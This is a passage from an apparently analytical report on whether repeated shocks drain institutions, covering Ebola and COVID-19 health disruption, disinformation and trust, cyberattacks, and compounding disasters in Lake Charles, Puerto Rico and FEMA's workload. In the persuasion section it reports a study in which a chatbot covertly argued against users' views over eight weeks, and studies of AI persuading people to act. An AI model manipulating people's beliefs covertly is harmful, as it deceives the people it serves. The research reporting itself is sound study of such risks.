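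According to David Evans, Markus Goldstein and Anna Popova, by May 2015 Ebola had killed about 8 per cent of Liberia's doctors, nurses and midwives and about 7 per cent of Sierra Leone's, compared with about 0.1 per cent of Liberia's general population. They estimated that deaths in childbirth in Liberia could more than double unless these workers were replaced. Training new doctors takes years, far longer than replacing a ruined clinic, which can be done in months.

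People also died because they couldn't get treatment for other diseases, or were afraid to seek it. Alyssa Parpia and colleagues estimated that the interruption of care caused about 10,600 additional deaths from malaria, HIV and tuberculosis, almost as many as Ebola itself caused. Their model assumed that access to care fell by half. When Jess Wilhelm and Stéphane Helleringer later reviewed studies of actual use of health services, they found an average fall of about 18 per cent. If the additional deaths were proportional to the fall in care, the total would be closer to 4,000. The true number may well be in between, because care fell much further in the worst-hit places. By either estimate, counting only Ebola deaths greatly understates the harm.

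Most rich countries would suffer less from an outbreak of the same size because they have more staff, better protective equipment and far less malaria. But the claim about worldwide dysfunction also has to cover poor countries, and Ebola is better evidence for them than Toronto's experience.

### COVID-19 as an upper bound

COVID-19 was much larger than a moderate outbreak, so its after-effects are the most we should expect from one. The waiting-list figures below come from NHS England, and the rest come from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN children's agency UNICEF.

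| Measure | Before | Worst point | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list for planned hospital care, England | 4.6 million (early 2020) | 7.8 million (2023) | about 7.3 million (end of 2025) |
| Waits of over a year, England | 1,600 (early 2020) | 436,000 (2021) | roughly 150,000 (end of 2025) |
| Infants with three doses of the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine, worldwide | 86% (2019) | 81% (2021) | 85% (2024) |
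| New tuberculosis diagnoses, worldwide | 7.1 million (2019) | 5.8 million (2020) | 8.3 million (2024) |

Tuberculosis services recovered fastest, and by 2022 they were diagnosing more people than before the pandemic, but WHO estimated that the disruption had by then caused about half a million additional tuberculosis deaths. Childhood vaccination has almost returned to its pre-pandemic level worldwide, but in some rich countries it is still falling. In the United States, measles vaccination among children starting school fell from 95.2 per cent in 2019–20 to 92.5 per cent in 2024–25, below the roughly 95 per cent needed to prevent outbreaks. That fall is probably due more to lost trust than to a shortage of nurses.

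Much of the growth in England's waiting list might have happened without the pandemic, even though the list looks like the clearest lasting damage. It had risen from about 2.5 million in 2012 to 4.6 million just before the pandemic, and at that pace it would have passed 6 million by the end of 2025. Strikes by doctors and nurses from late 2022, partly over pay, also postponed more than a million appointments. Perhaps about a million of the 7.3 million cases are due to the pandemic and the slow recovery from it.

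The number of health workers has recovered better than many people expected. The American nursing workforce shrank by more than 100,000 in 2021, but by 2023 it was about 6 per cent larger than before the pandemic, according to David Auerbach and colleagues. English hospitals also employ many more people than in 2019. Yet Ara Darzi's 2024 review for the British government found 12 per cent less surgical activity per surgeon. Darzi blamed this partly on worn-out buildings and on beds occupied by patients who were well enough to leave but had nowhere to go. Staff sickness in the English health service has also stayed higher, at about 5 per cent in 2024 against just over 4 per cent in 2019.

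Recovery slowed after the pandemic, as premise 4 requires, mostly because output per worker fell, which staff counts don't measure. The support for premise 5 is weaker. If global vaccination was within about a point of its old level five years after a shock of this size, a single moderate outbreak is unlikely to permanently harm a well-funded health system. A second shock during those five years would still have hit health systems with long waiting lists and tired staff. If a health system takes three years to repair half its damage, the model with weakening recovery requires at least three and a half years between 10-point shocks, compared with about five weeks in the cyberattack example.

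### What health systems learn and forget

Outbreaks also leave some countries better prepared. When Ebola broke out in Guinea in December 2013, officials took about three months to identify it. When it returned to the same part of the country in early 2021, they declared an outbreak within weeks and began vaccinating nine days later. They used a vaccine that researchers had tested in Guinea during the first epidemic. The second outbreak ended after 23 cases. South Korea had 186 cases of the respiratory disease MERS in 2015, most of them caught in hospitals. It then changed its law so that laboratories could use new tests in an emergency, which helped it test widely for COVID-19 within weeks of its first case.

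The COVID-19 pandemic led to vaccines based on messenger RNA, which manufacturers can redesign quickly for a new pathogen. Regulators authorised the first one about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. AI could shorten such work further. In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, small teams used the model to plan how to protect crops from a fictional engineered disease, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it.

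Governments have kept only some of these gains. England stopped its national monitoring of sewage for COVID-19 in 2022 and ended its large household infection survey in 2023. In August 2025 the US government cancelled 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, and in January 2026 the United States left WHO. But WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, and many countries still run the sequencing laboratories they built during the pandemic. Surveillance programs are easy to cut when they have found nothing for several years. South Korea's new testing law, by contrast, cost almost nothing to keep in force until the country needed it.

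## Disinformation and trust in institutions

The public's willingness to act on official advice helps institutions absorb shocks, as spare beds and cash do. A health service can't vaccinate people who won't come, and a fire chief can't evacuate a town whose residents think the order is a hoax. Disinformation (falsehoods spread on purpose) could wear down that willingness. It can also cause a shock by itself, such as a riot or a disrupted service, and can make people respond worse to a fire, an outbreak or a cyberattack.

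### Fakes that cause a disruption

In December 2025, after a small earthquake in Lancashire, a picture spread online that appeared to show a half-collapsed railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, stopped trains for about an hour and a half while staff inspected the bridge, and 32 services ran late. The bridge was undamaged and the picture was probably AI-made. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon made US share futures dip briefly (*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, 2025). *Fake warnings of nuclear attack* (Lister, Vlasova and Chernova, 2026) reports that hackers put false warnings of a nuclear attack on emergency apps in Russia and Ukraine on the night of 1 November 2026.

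None of these examples comes close to a moderate shock, though the English riots of summer 2024 come closer. After a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, posts falsely described him as a Muslim asylum seeker. Riots followed in many towns for about a week, and police made more than a thousand arrests. But the rumour was a few lines of text with an invented name, which anyone could have written without AI, and it spread among people who were already angry about immigration.

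Most AI fakes probably do little harm. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, assessed 112 items that the fact-checking charity Full Fact had investigated. They judged that 66 had little or no potential to cause a specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed them. Twenty-two items had at least a million views, and more than half of those were among the 66. Fact-checkers choose claims that look worth checking, so a random sample might well have less potential for harm. The other 46 items had the potential for harm, which is a weaker finding than observed harm.

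### How well AI persuades people

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the most realistic test so far. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against one group's opinions of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. With another group, the chatbot openly tried to change people's minds in a single conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

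Part of the gap arose because 40 per cent of the first group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. But the hidden arguments were evidently weaker too. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60 per cent, it would be less than 0.06 standard deviations per person in that group, under a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

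In an emergency, people's actions matter more than their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to British adults for about seven minutes and urge them to sign a real petition. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed the most minds did not win the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the cause. If rumours work the same way, they may do more to make distrustful people act than to create new distrust. However, signing a petition is a much smaller step than ignoring an evacuation order, and the participants were paid to take part.

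The effects on opinion also fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 per cent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If 40 per cent remained each month and people had one conversation every month, the formula for constant recovery gives a peak of 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of one conversation. The effect would build up further if the last part of it faded more slowly than the rest, which is quite possible.

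False content also reaches people unevenly. Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that 1 per cent of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 80 per cent of exposure to fake news sources during the 2016 American election. This is reassuring about elections, because the whole electorate decides the result, but in an emergency a few people can do a lot of damage. After Hurricane Helene struck the south-eastern United States in 2024, federal workers paused relief efforts because of threats, and the authorities arrested one man over them, according to The Week's *Are climate conspiracy theories undermining disaster response?*.

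### From a false warning to the next emergency

In the invented year, someone cloned a fire chief's voice and sent people along a road that the fire then crossed. The longer-term worry is about the next fire:

1. A false warning, or doubt about a true one, makes people less sure what to believe.
2. Fewer of them follow the next genuine instruction.
3. More people are hurt, or recovery takes longer.
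4. The public blames the authorities.
5. Still fewer people comply in the emergency after that.

Tornadoes provide the best measurements of how false warnings affect behaviour, because about three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. But JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the rate of false alarms in their county did not predict whether they took shelter. Deaths are harder to misreport than one's own behaviour, which favours the first study, but the link remains disputed. Both studies also concern honest mistakes by forecasters. A forged warning might reduce trust in the fire service less than a mistaken one, because people can blame the forger.

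Officials can worsen the loss of trust by sounding too sure. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* describes a randomised trial of two versions of a government announcement about a vaccine, one of which admitted uncertainty. People trusted both versions equally at first. After they read conflicting information, those who had seen the confident version trusted the official less, by 0.34 standard deviations.

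The later steps are harder to establish. During the Ebola epidemic, Robert Blair, Benjamin Morse and Lily Tsai surveyed people in Monrovia, Liberia's capital. Those who distrusted the government took fewer precautions and complied less with its restrictions, and those who had suffered hardship in the epidemic trusted it less. Both findings fit the loop, but a single survey can't show whether the distrust or the hardship came first, and people who distrusted the government may have had good reasons that also explain their hardship.

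Evidence from recent emergencies is mostly about what people posted. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) found a wave of invented severe-weather alerts in September, and Daflos (2026), in *B.C. wildfires being exploited by bad actors, Russian operatives, profiteers*, reported similar exploitation of fires in Canada the month before. False claims after the 2024 hurricanes had more than 160 million views, according to Brookings' *Fighting hurricane misinformation requires aggressive pushback*, but views don't show that anyone changed their plans. The most direct evidence that people did comes from a Forest Service official, quoted by The Week, who said that people who needed help after Helene were refusing it because of rumours about the government. One such rumour, that the federal disaster agency would seize the homes of people who applied for aid, had already spread after the Maui fires of 2023,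 according to Grist's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026). Most of these stories seem to have started with people rather than AI.

Fakes could mislead rescuers too. During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, stranded people posted their addresses online, and researchers later mapped these requests for help. *CrisisFake* (2026) warns that invented reports of blocked roads or collapsed bridges could distort such maps. This is still an assumption, but the Lancaster picture shows that a fake can delay an organisation even when it responds correctly.

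Researchers have measured some links in the loop separately, but nobody has studied the whole loop. Even if every link is real, the loss of compliance doesn't have to keep growing. Suppose a false order makes 10 per cent of residents ignore the next genuine one, and every 10 points of lost compliance lead to a loss of another 4 points in the emergency after that. The losses are 10, 4 and 1.6 points, and they soon become negligible. If every 10 points lead to a loss of another 11, the loss grows with each emergency. The real ratio is unknown, and it depends partly on how much trust people regain between emergencies.

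### Trust after a cyberattack

The best-known evidence that cyberattacks damage trust comes from Düsseldorf, where ransomware crippled a university hospital in September 2020. About three weeks later, Ryan Shandler and Miguel Alberto Gomez surveyed 707 people in the surrounding state. Respondents who knew of the attack were less confident that the government could prevent future cyberattacks than similar respondents who had not heard of it, by about 0.2 points on a six-point scale.

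This is a small difference on a narrow question, and the attack may not have caused it. People who follow the news closely enough to have heard about an attack on a hospital's computers may already have been more sceptical, and there was no earlier survey to check this against. Shandler and Gomez attribute the loss to dread, which they say lowered confidence more than anger raised it. But in their figures the two effects almost cancel out (−0.061 and +0.067), which leaves most of the loss unexplained. Shandler, Dor and Canetti call the loss enduring in *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* (2022), but a single survey can't show whether it lasted.

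Later studies are mixed. *Trust at Risk* (2024) also covers 707 Germans after a ransomware attack, apparently the same people, so it can't count as a replication. *The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust* (2024) showed people simulated attacks on infrastructure and found no loss of trust in the government's ability to protect them. Among Americans, trust rose because the attacks made them angry. *Fear over facts* (Dor, Shandler and colleagues, 2024) had the advantage of surveying the same people before and after a real attack on an Israeli hospital. It studied fear of cyberattacks and found that people's reactions depended on their existing beliefs, which is a reason for caution about the Düsseldorf comparison.

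Distrust may also spread from one institution to another. Shandler, DeMattee and Schneier (2025), in *Cyberattacks Shake Voters’ Trust in Elections, Regardless of Party*, studied more than 3,000 American voters around the 2024 election and showed some of them fictional news reports. Reports of cyberattacks reduced trust in the vote even when the target was the power grid. This resembles a logical connection between infrastructures, since the grid and the vote are linked only through people's opinions.

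Even a fabricated failure can increase distrust of government. Ahmed, Masood and colleagues (2025), in *False failures, real distrust*, showed some participants an AI-made picture of a collapsed bridge. Among 303 Americans, distrust of the government was 3.48 on a five-point scale for those who saw the picture and 3.19 for those who did not. Among 310 Singaporeans, there was no difference. The comparison group saw no picture, so a genuine photograph might have had the same effect.

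### Trust decades after an epidemic

Only studies of epidemics have followed trust for long enough to show lasting damage. Arnstein Aassve and colleagues compared Americans whose ancestors emigrated from various countries before the Spanish flu of 1918 with those whose ancestors left after it. For every additional death per thousand people in the country of origin, descendants of those who had lived through the flu there were 1.4 percentage points less likely to trust other people. The flu killed tens of millions worldwide and overlapped with a world war, so the result is weak evidence about moderate outbreaks. The study also measured trust in strangers, which can move differently from trust in institutions. *Social and political trust diverge during a crisis* found that Americans' trust in the federal government fell from one survey to the next during 2020 while their trust in each other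 rose.

Cevat Giray Aksoy, Barry Eichengreen and Orkun Saka used surveys of about 750,000 people in 142 countries, all taken before COVID-19. They found that people who had lived through an epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25 had less confidence in their government, its leaders and elections later in life. Most of the effect came from people who had lived under weak governments, which suggests that they were reacting to the government's poor response as well as to the disease.

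| Shock | Last measurement of trust | Had the loss faded? |
|---|---|---|
| Düsseldorf hospital attack | about three weeks later | unknown |
| Fictional cyberattacks, United States | around the 2024 election | unknown |
| Fake bridge collapse, United States | immediately | unknown |
| COVID-19, United States | late 2020 | no, trust was still falling |
| Epidemics in early adulthood | years or decades later | no |
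| Spanish flu | decades later, in descendants | no |

### Is doubting everything worse than believing a lie?

Some researchers argue that the main danger of AI fakes is that people will stop believing anything. In ordinary conditions, a simple calculation supports this. Suppose that 95 of every 100 emergency messages are genuine, and that people act on 80 per cent of the genuine ones and 40 per cent of the fakes. They then act on two fakes. If doubt makes them 10 percentage points less likely to act on any message, they ignore another 9.5 genuine messages and avoid only half a fake. Doubt therefore does more harm than good, unless acting on a fake is more than 19 times as dangerous as ignoring a genuine message. Alberto Acerbi, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier used simulation to reach a similar conclusion about news in general.

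A fake that sends people into a fire could be that dangerous, since people who ignore a genuine warning often come to no harm. Most fakes, though, are far less harmful. The answer also depends on how common fakes are. If half of all messages were fake, the same loss of belief would prevent as many mistakes as it caused, and scepticism would be a reasonable defence.

It is less clear that AI fakes cause general doubt. In a British experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, a fake video of Barack Obama left more viewers unsure than deceived, and the unsure viewers trusted news on social media less. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues tested whether politicians can exploit such doubt by dismissing true stories as fake. The tactic worked against written reports of a scandal but not against video, though the experiments predate today's video generators. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues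 count 94 of their 112 items as adding to public distrust of information, but they assume this effect as part of their method, citing a 2016 newspaper essay.

They also cite two more directly relevant studies. A four-country survey by Michael Hameleers and colleagues found that people who thought they were being deliberately misled about COVID-19 were less willing to follow the guidelines, while those who thought the information was merely inaccurate were more willing. In an American experiment, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that alarming messages about disinformation made people less satisfied with democracy. Public warnings about AI fakes could therefore cause some of the doubt they are meant to prevent. Labels may not help much either, since Bengio and colleagues report that marking content as AI-generated has not proved effective against manipulation.

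### Whether trust refills

Trust can rise after a shock. George W. Bush's approval rating went from 51 to 90 per cent within two weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the share of Americans who trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time rose above half. Much of that gain disappeared within about a year. This suggests that trust tends to return to its usual level after rising as well as after falling.

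Trust in government can fall a long way. According to the Pew Research Center, about 73 per cent of Americans trusted the federal government in 1958, roughly a quarter did by 1980, and 17 per cent did in 2025. Most of the decline came during the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, long before generative AI. People had learned that officials had lied to them, so the government had not deserved some of the trust it lost. Confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic also fell in England in May 2020, after newspapers reported that the prime minister's chief adviser had travelled across the country during lockdown. Daisy Fancourt and colleagues found no such fall in Scotland or Wales, and confidence in England had not recovered almost three weeks later.

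Better service can raise trust too. In Sierra Leone, Darin Christensen and colleagues introduced either monitoring by local residents or awards for good staff at randomly chosen clinics. When Ebola arrived about a year later, the areas around those clinics reported 62 per cent more cases than areas around other clinics, apparently because more sick people were willing to come forward. Fewer patients died in the areas with the programs.

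Trust therefore mostly recovers after a shock, but only to a level that depends on how well institutions perform. One forged warning or one hospital attack is unlikely to do lasting damage if the authorities handle it competently. A run of badly handled shocks could lower that level, and the epidemic studies suggest that the loss would last longest among the young. A single bad year affects the eight birth cohorts then aged 18 to 25, while ten bad years in a row would affect seventeen. Many of those people would still be voting, paying taxes and deciding whether to vaccinate their children forty years later.

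## How communities and agencies cope with one disaster after another

In the first hours of a disaster, much of the help comes from people nearby, whether or not they trust the authorities. If bystanders help every time, a society has a buffer that official plans leave out. Premise 3, that shocks drain buffers faster than institutions can refill them, depends partly on whether people keep helping through a long run of shocks, and on whether their help can replace the work of hospitals, insurers and emergency agencies.

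### What people do when disaster strikes

Sociologists have studied disasters since the Second World War and mostly found people who were calm, busy and generous, unlike the stampeding crowds and looters in films. In *Disasters and Mental Health*, written in 1961 and published in 1996, Charles Fritz asked why large disasters produce "such mentally healthy conditions". He answered that a disaster turns private troubles into shared ones and gives everybody something useful to do. According to *The Therapeutic Community Revisited*, Fritz and Allen Barton developed the idea of a "therapeutic community", in which survivors look after each other.

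Quarantelli and Dynes (1971), in *Images of Disaster Behavior*, treated the popular picture of how people behave in disasters as a set of myths. Quarantelli (1994), in *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters*, reported that looting and violent crime are rare during the emergency itself, at least in rich, urban, Western countries. He revisited six of the myths in *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities* (2008) and still found solid evidence against four: that people panic, abandon their duties, wait passively for help and cannot cope. He still found looting very rare in typical Western disasters, but was less certain about other cases.

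According to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, people usually panic only when they think that they are about to be trapped in a confined space, that the ways out are closing, that only flight can save them and that nobody can help. The false evacuation order in the invented year might have met all these conditions, but a failure of card payments meets none of them.

More recent work is mostly consistent with the early findings. Louis-Charles, Aguirre and Kitnurse interviewed survivors of the 2017 Caribbean hurricanes, who described strong solidarity, although the news media had reported mass looting.

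Neighbours can help much more with some shocks than with others. They can dig people out of rubble, cook for them and drive them to a clinic, but they can't decrypt a hospital's records or run a bank's payment system. In an outbreak, gathering to help can spread the disease. So for many AI-enabled shocks, neighbours' help would make the disruption easier to live with but might not shorten it much.

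### When the helpers need help

Most of these findings come from disasters that left the surrounding region intact. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Quarantelli argued in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, that catastrophes differ from disasters in kind as well as size.

| | Disaster | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | The 1985 Mexico City earthquake destroyed under 2% of housing | Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged over 90% of homes on St Croix in 1989 |
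| Responders | Most police, fire and medical buildings survive | Hurricane Andrew wrecked many of them in southern Florida in 1992 |
| Neighbours | Help pours in from nearby towns | Nearby towns need help themselves |
| Daily life | 12,000 people went to a Los Angeles racetrack on the day of the 1994 earthquake | Work, schools, transport and telephones stop together |

Several moderate shocks at once could have some of the same effects as a catastrophe, even though a single one is not a catastrophe by this definition. For example, ransomware in every hospital in a region would also rule out help from neighbours.

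Quarantelli thought that individuals behave about as well in catastrophes as in disasters, but that organisations do worse. In catastrophes, organisations take longer to work out what has happened, pass on less accurate information and find it harder to coordinate. The claim that compounding shocks could wear down institutions is mainly about organisations, so the good behaviour of individuals is weaker evidence against it than it may seem. People did loot widely on St Croix after Hurricane Hugo. To explain this, researchers have pointed to the extent of the destruction, ineffective officials, and high crime and inequality before the storm.

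Officials can also do harm by expecting the public to behave badly. Lee Clarke and Caron Chess wrote in 2008 about "elite panic", in which people in power fear a panic, cause one or panic themselves. Two days after Katrina, the mayor of New Orleans ordered 1,500 police officers to stop searching for survivors and go after looters. Kathleen Tierney argued in *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests* that the myth of the panicking public revived after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because it suited organisations that wanted a larger role in domestic security, including the information technology industry. Her argument is a reason to be careful with predictions of social breakdown from companies that sell protection against AI.

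### Disasters with someone to blame

Human-caused disasters can divide a community for years. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil into waters that the town of Cordova depended on for fishing. The sociologist William Freudenburg used the term "corrosive community" for a place where such an event leaves people distrustful of the authorities and each other. He attributed this mainly to uncertainty about the harm, a sense that those responsible had failed in their duty, and lawsuits.

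J. Steven Picou, Brent Marshall and Duane Gill studied Cordova and found that people involved in the litigation reported more stress and more damage to the community. The lawsuits may not explain all of the difference, because the fishermen who had lost most were also likely to sue. A jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994, but the litigation was still going in 2008, 19 years after the spill, when the Supreme Court cut the award to about $500 million.

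Earlier researchers had seen no important difference between how people behave in natural and technological disasters. Both views could be right, since the earlier work mostly covered the emergency itself and Picou and colleagues studied the years after it.

No study seems to have followed a community through a shock that AI demonstrably caused. The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 may be the closest precedent for an engineered outbreak with a hidden culprit. Twenty-two people fell ill, five of whom died. Health officials quickly gave antibiotics to staff at the US Capitol, but a Washington sorting office that had handled the letters stayed open for several more days, and two of its workers died. Many postal workers blamed their employer and the health authorities. Investigators wrongly pursued one scientist for years before naming another in 2008.

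After cyber incidents, disputes have mostly been between organisations. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights after the CrowdStrike failure and sued the company, which blamed Delta for recovering slowly. Patients and medical providers filed dozens of lawsuits over the attack on Change Healthcare. These disputes take money and managers' time, but they are very different from a rift between neighbours. The Southport riots, which began with a false rumour about the killer's identity, were closer to that.

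A reasonable guess is that AI-enabled shocks would bring people together at first if the harm was visible, as in a blackout, and divide them later if nobody could tell who was responsible. A cyberattack may produce less solidarity even at the start, because a patient who can't get a prescription may not know that thousands of others can't either.

### Lake Charles, 2020 to 2021

Lake Charles, a Louisiana city of about 77,000 people, went through a particularly well-documented run of disasters during the pandemic. Unemployment in the surrounding Calcasieu Parish (equivalent to a county) had already risen from 3.9 per cent in 2019 to an average of 9.5 per cent in 2020. The National Academies' *Compounding Disasters in Gulf Coast Communities 2020-2021* (2024) describes what followed. The costs and deaths in the table cover the whole area each storm hit.

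| Date | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2020 | Hurricane Laura | $19 billion in damage, 47 deaths; power took 5 to 6 weeks to return |
| 9 October 2020 | Hurricane Delta | $2.9 billion in damage, 2 deaths; tore tarpaulins off damaged roofs |
| February 2021 | Winter Storm Uri | Pipes burst in buildings still awaiting repair |
| May 2021 | Rainstorm | About a foot of rain in a day; flooded areas that had never flooded before |
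| August 2021 | Hurricane Ida | Did little damage there, but drew resources to south-east Louisiana |

Hurricane Laura was too costly to count as a moderate shock, but Hurricane Delta was well within the range. Together they damaged about 50,000 homes in the parish.

Debris from one event made the next worse. After Laura, residents piled the remains of their homes beside the road. Before Delta arrived, the authorities told them to "secure your debris", but most couldn't, and Delta's wind and water scattered it. Some was still there the following May, when it clogged the storm drains and helped flood streets where few people had flood insurance.

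The paperwork had a similar problem. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which pays for much of American disaster recovery, and the insurers wanted to know which storm had caused which damage, but often nobody could tell. Because of the pandemic, inspectors judged many houses from the road and marked some repairable ones for demolition. The city then had local engineers reinspect them, which delayed repairs.

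In July 2021, 2,133 households in the parish were still living in temporary units, according to the water news service Circle of Blue. Local schools lost 6,000 to 7,000 pupils and about $50 million in funding because of the disasters. Fifteen of the parish's 18 fire stations were too badly damaged to house their engines safely, so the disasters partly met Quarantelli's definition of a catastrophe.

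Yet local officials and charity workers in Louisiana described strong solidarity and said the storms had restored a closeness the pandemic had taken away. The therapeutic community, in which people help each other after a disaster, apparently survived five disasters in a year. But the 30 people who gave evidence worked in relief or government and had mostly stayed in the area. Residents who gave up and left might have described it differently.

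### What repetition uses up

For their perspective paper *Exploring recovery complexity in the context of consecutive disasters*, Buijs, Sauer and colleagues (2026) used discussion and literature searches to choose examples of interrupted recovery from around the world. The examples show how repeated disasters can slow recovery, but not how often they do so or by how much.

When disasters follow one another, money runs short at every level. In the Philippines, Typhoon Haiyan in 2013 and a drought two years later cut farmers' incomes, and many took out loans. Two more typhoons then forced them to borrow again before they had repaid the first loans. Mozambique was moving 30,000 families to higher ground after floods in 2007 when new floods displaced another 21,000 in 2008, which delayed the project by several years. A modelling study found that a run of Caribbean cyclones and Italian earthquakes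 could empty the European Union's disaster fund, leaving too little for other countries.

Disaster aid was slow to reach Louisiana. The news outlet Capital B reported that about two years after Hurricane Laura, the federal government had made some $2.3 billion available for repairs in the state, including about $500 million for Lake Charles, and the governor wanted roughly $1 billion more. It also reported that at one stage 15,000 homeowners had begun applying to the state's repair programme and fewer than 900 had received any money. The quickest help came from money meant for the pandemic. Calcasieu Parish had an allocation of $39.5 million in flexible pandemic relief, and local officials used such funds for emergency rent and utility bills while they waited for disaster aid, as the National Academies found.

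Insurance is a shared buffer, so a run of claims can leave even people who suffered no damage without cover. The engineer Tracy Kijewski-Correa wrote in The Apopka Voice that the storms of 2020 and 2021 bankrupted a dozen Louisiana insurers and that the trouble spread to neighbouring Alabama. With cyber insurance, payment can also depend on who the attacker was. After the NotPetya attack, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, but its insurers refused to pay, arguing that a Russian military attack was an act of war. Merck won twice in court and settled with the last of the insurers in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

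Staff wear out, and those who leave take their experience with them. On the Gulf Coast, relief workers' own homes were damaged. Some workers burned out and resigned, and their colleagues had to train replacements while demand was still rising. Many volunteers were retirees who stayed away for fear of COVID-19, and some had still not returned by late 2022. In Mozambique, Cyclones Idai and Kenneth struck six weeks apart in 2019 and left the welfare and justice services less able to protect children, as well as people who had lost their identity papers or proof of property. Outbreaks can weaken services more directly, by killing or exhausting health workers.

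Skilled labour and materials run short after a disaster because everyone in the region needs them at once. A sheet of plasterboard cost twice as much in Lake Charles as in Houston. The storms had also destroyed so much housing that builders couldn't find anywhere affordable to live, which left the city severely short of workers, according to The Common Reader's *Part of Lake Charles, Louisiana, Is Gone*. Cyberattacks wouldn't destroy workers' housing, but a wave of them would leave many organisations competing for the same few specialists, and an attack on power equipment could leave organisations competing for the same transformers.

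Responding to emergencies can take money, staff and attention away from longer-term work, and attention is the hardest of these to measure. Haiti has received disaster aid worth about 20 per cent of its government's annual budget, but most of it has paid for immediate relief and comparatively little for reconstruction. Ken Austin, who manages emergencies in Fresno County, California, had to ask a Circle of Blue reporter to repeat a question about drought because a request about a fire had just come in. In information technology departments, technicians who are rebuilding one system aren't testing patches for the others, so the next attack may be easier.

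### Puerto Rico, 2017 to 2020

Hurricane Irma only brushed Puerto Rico in September 2017, but it damaged the electricity grid, and emergency supplies from the island went to neighbours that had suffered more. Two weeks later Hurricane Maria crossed the whole island. Machlis, Román and Pickett (2022), in *A framework for research on recurrent acute disasters*, cite an estimate of more than 4,000 deaths. That estimate comes from a household survey with a range of roughly 800 to 8,500, and the government later adopted a figure of 2,975.

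Sending the supplies away was sensible when Irma was the only emergency, but it meant that a fairly mild first shock had used up reserves just before a much larger one. Puerto Rico's government had no financial reserves even before the storms. It had sought protection from its creditors in May, with more than $70 billion of debt. Restoring electricity to everyone took about 11 months.

A drought forced Puerto Rico to ration water in 2019, and a series of earthquakes of up to magnitude 6.4 began around the end of that year. In Guánica, near the epicentre, Hurricane Maria had already destroyed or severely damaged about 18 per cent of occupied homes. The earthquakes also cut power in the north of the island, where the grid was still weak.

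Machlis and colleagues suggest that Hurricane Maria made Puerto Ricans more alert to health risks, which may partly explain why 73 per cent of them had been vaccinated against COVID-19 when the paper was written. But the hurricanes had also reduced public trust in the government.

Puerto Rico is limited evidence for the claim because Maria was a catastrophe that would have overwhelmed the island even if Irma had missed it. The case supports the idea that one shock can use up supplies needed for the next, but it can't show how many of the deaths, or how much of the delay, resulted from one hurricane following the other.

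### An agency that is never between disasters

FEMA always has disasters to manage, even though a single town may go years without one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, counted more than 600 major disasters that FEMA still had open in August 2024, some nearly 20 years old. If about 60 new ones are added each year, each stays open for roughly ten years on average. Much of the work on open disasters is slow construction and accounting, so the count overstates FEMA's daily emergency work.

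An agency with little spare capacity can slow down a great deal without any of its staff tiring. Suppose disasters arrive at random, the agency deals with them one at a time, and the work each one needs varies widely. The standard formula for such a queue is

average time to finish = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If the agency can finish work on ten disasters a year and eight occur, recovery from each takes six months on average, including the wait. With nine disasters a year, the average rises to one year, and with nine and a half, to two years. A 19 per cent increase in disasters, from eight to nine and a half a year, therefore makes recovery take four times as long. Like the model of a repair crew with a yearly limit, this queue model supports premise 4 but not premise 5.

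FEMA seems to work near its limits. In October 2024, between Hurricanes Helene and Milton, only about 9 per cent of its disaster staff were free to deploy. GAO found that the agency began the 2025 hurricane season with 12 per cent available. Its workforce also shrank from about 25,800 to 23,350 in the first five months of that year, largely because of the Trump administration's staff cuts. The government chose to reduce this spare capacity without a disaster forcing it to, and could presumably choose to rebuild it.

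In August 2023 and again in August 2024, FEMA paused payments for many older recovery projects to save cash for new emergencies. A new disaster can therefore delay repairs from an earlier one, even if the two are a thousand miles apart.

States also lend each other crews, and so do water utilities. Alessandra Jerolleman, who teaches emergency management, told Circle of Blue that this works well when only part of the country needs help but becomes much harder "when everybody's impacted". Unlike most storms, a flaw in widely used software might affect every state. FEMA can't repair hacked computers, and CISA, the American agency that helps victims of cyberattacks, reportedly lost nearly a third of its staff in the first half of 2025.

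### Has anyone measured the slowdown?

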